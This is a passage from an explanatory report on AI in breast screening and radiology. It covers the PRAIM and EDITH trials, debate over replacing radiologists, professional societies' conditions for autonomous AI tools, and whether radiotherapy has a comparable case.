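The German study PRAIM was larger, with 463,094 women, but not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled a similar share of women in both groups. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI, made by Vara, labelled some mammograms as normal and alerted radiologists who were about to clear one it rated as suspicious. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups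 may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

PRAIM also gives some idea of what might happen without radiologists. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers, a little over 1% of the cancers found in the AI group, on mammograms that the AI had labelled normal. An autonomous system would have cleared those 20 women. The true number of cancers on those mammograms may be higher, because the label could have made radiologists look less carefully.

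An AI tool that replaces one of two readers is not autonomous, because its result alone never closes a case. The remaining radiologist can still find a cancer that the AI misses, although specialists in Taib and colleagues' experiment often failed to do so. An autonomous system lacks this protection. The table compares who reads a mammogram under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | If AI rates the mammogram low-risk | If AI rates it high-risk |
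|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, with an alert if one is about to clear it |
| EDITH, AI as second reader | One specialist | One specialist, then arbitration if they disagree with the AI |
| EDITH, AI as triage | One specialist | Two specialists, with arbitration if the risk is very high |
| Vara's 2026 certificate | Nobody, if the software reports it as normal | Radiologist |

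### The EDITH trial

The EDITH trial will test two of these arrangements in the UK. NHS England announced in November 2026 that recruitment had begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites (*First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). The trial's registration gave May as the planned start.

The ISRCTN registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) sets a target of 660,000 women. The trial randomises clinic days, not women, so all women screened at a centre on the same day have their mammograms read the same way. A third of the days use ordinary double reading. On another third, the AI replaces the second reader. On the rest, the AI rates each mammogram first, and the specialists can see its rating. Women can opt out.

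The researchers want to know whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a figure based on MASAI. With about 220,000 women in each group, that would be 220 more cancers. They will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000 women, or 440 in a group that size. They will also record how long specialists spend reading and how many mammograms they read in a batch, which may help show whether AI makes specialists less careful.

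The first results will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers. They need either a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up to count those. If recruitment ends in November 2028 as planned, a full answer is unlikely before the end of 2031.

Even a very good result would not show that AI can clear mammograms alone, because at least one specialist looks at every mammogram in the trial. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, saying that "all clinical decisions" will remain with NHS staff. But the triage group could strengthen the case for leaving low-risk mammograms to AI if a single specialist finds very few cancers among thousands of them and few interval cancers appear later.

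### Whether hospitals should replace radiologists

Mitchell Katz, the New York hospital chief, would replace many radiologists with AI if the rules allowed it, and he thinks hospitals should not have to wait that long. According to Semafor, he told a conference in 2026 that AI was now "better than human beings" at finding breast cancer.

Some evidence supports that claim. In the Italian study by Brancato and colleagues, AI alone found more cancers than the average radiologist working alone. This comparison is fair for New York because American hospitals usually have one radiologist read each mammogram. But radiologists who could see the AI's result did slightly better than the AI, so replacing them would save money but give up a small gain in accuracy.

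The colleges base their answer partly on evidence. Even if mammography software found breast cancer as well as a radiologist does, it could fall short of what the American College of Radiology and RSNA asked for in their letter to the FDA, because software trained to find breast cancer may ignore everything else. The Royal College of Radiologists also wants evidence that a tool works consistently in varied settings, and wants departments to deal with its effects on training before they introduce it. If AI read every normal X-ray, trainees would have fewer chances to learn what normal looks like.

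They also argue that AI will not solve the shortage of specialists soon. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, told LBC that EDITH could show how AI can act as "a second pair of eyes" but would not be a quick fix. More than a fifth of the UK's breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030. Katz could use that figure to argue for faster change, since a programme without enough radiologists cannot give every mammogram two readers.

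Much of the disagreement is about which tasks to hand over to AI. The evidence is strongest for normal chest X-rays and low-risk mammograms, and much weaker for the rest of a radiologist's work. A hospital that let AI clear 10% or 20% of its chest X-rays would still need radiologists for the others, and for CT, MRI and biopsies.

### Conditions for letting a tool work alone

The five radiology societies behind *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* set out in 2024 what a department should have in place before a tool works autonomously. Their conditions are:

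- strict performance standards, with comprehensive and continuous testing
- a study of how the tool fails, because the manufacturer's accuracy figures may not hold in other hospitals
- monitoring that finds and corrects errors promptly
- staff who can recognise failures and a simple way to switch the tool off
- a record that lets people identify what the tool did
- a process for preventing the same mistake from happening again

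The societies do not say whether wrongly clearing 60 patients in 30,000 would be acceptable, or whether the tool should be compared with one radiologist, two, or none. They acknowledge that having no radiologist may be the relevant comparison in places with few radiologists, but warn that AI may lack the judgement needed for difficult cases.

Monitoring is the hardest condition to meet, because an X-ray that AI clears alone has no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's result. The societies suggest reading a random sample. In the earlier example, radiologists could reread 5% of the 30,000 cleared X-rays, or 1,500 a year, which would take about 50 hours. At a miss rate of 0.2%, they would expect to find three misses. If they found six the following year, the tool's miss rate might have doubled, or the increase might be due to chance.

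A department would also learn about these errors only after patients had gone home with normal reports. To catch them earlier, the societies suggest software that detects X-rays unlike those the tool was trained on, or a second AI model that reads the same images. Either could send a doubtful X-ray to a radiologist before the report goes out. But two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct report than it seems.

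Oxipit's three stages and its monitoring dashboard meet some of these conditions. The societies wrote in 2024 that comprehensive systems for continuous monitoring were not yet mature, so a hospital that wanted to follow their advice would have to wait or build much of the monitoring itself.

### Is there a radiotherapy equivalent?

No company seems to have approval for radiotherapy software that accepts contours or treatment plans without professional review, and in England NICE makes review a condition of using AI contouring. Some radiotherapy machines do act automatically, for example by switching off the beam when the patient moves out of position and switching it on again when the patient returns, but within limits that staff have already set for a plan that an oncologist has approved.

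An AI tool can report straightforward normal chest X-rays without a specialist's review because a normal result usually leads to no further action. Radiotherapy has no comparable group of patients, since everyone with a treatment plan receives a high dose of radiation.

In radiotherapy, the nearest equivalent to a clearly normal X-ray might be the outline of an organ far from the target. In a man having radiotherapy to his prostate, the kidneys receive almost no dose, so an outline that is 5 mm out would make no difference to the plan. Software could calculate whether any plausible error in an outline would push an organ over its dose limit, and flag the outline for review only if it would. Ireland's NCCP, which accepts a human on the loop in some circumstances, might allow this after enough testing. But it would save little time, because reviewers are already advised to concentrate on the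 outlines that affect the dose, and the oncologist would still have to draw or check the tumour's outline.
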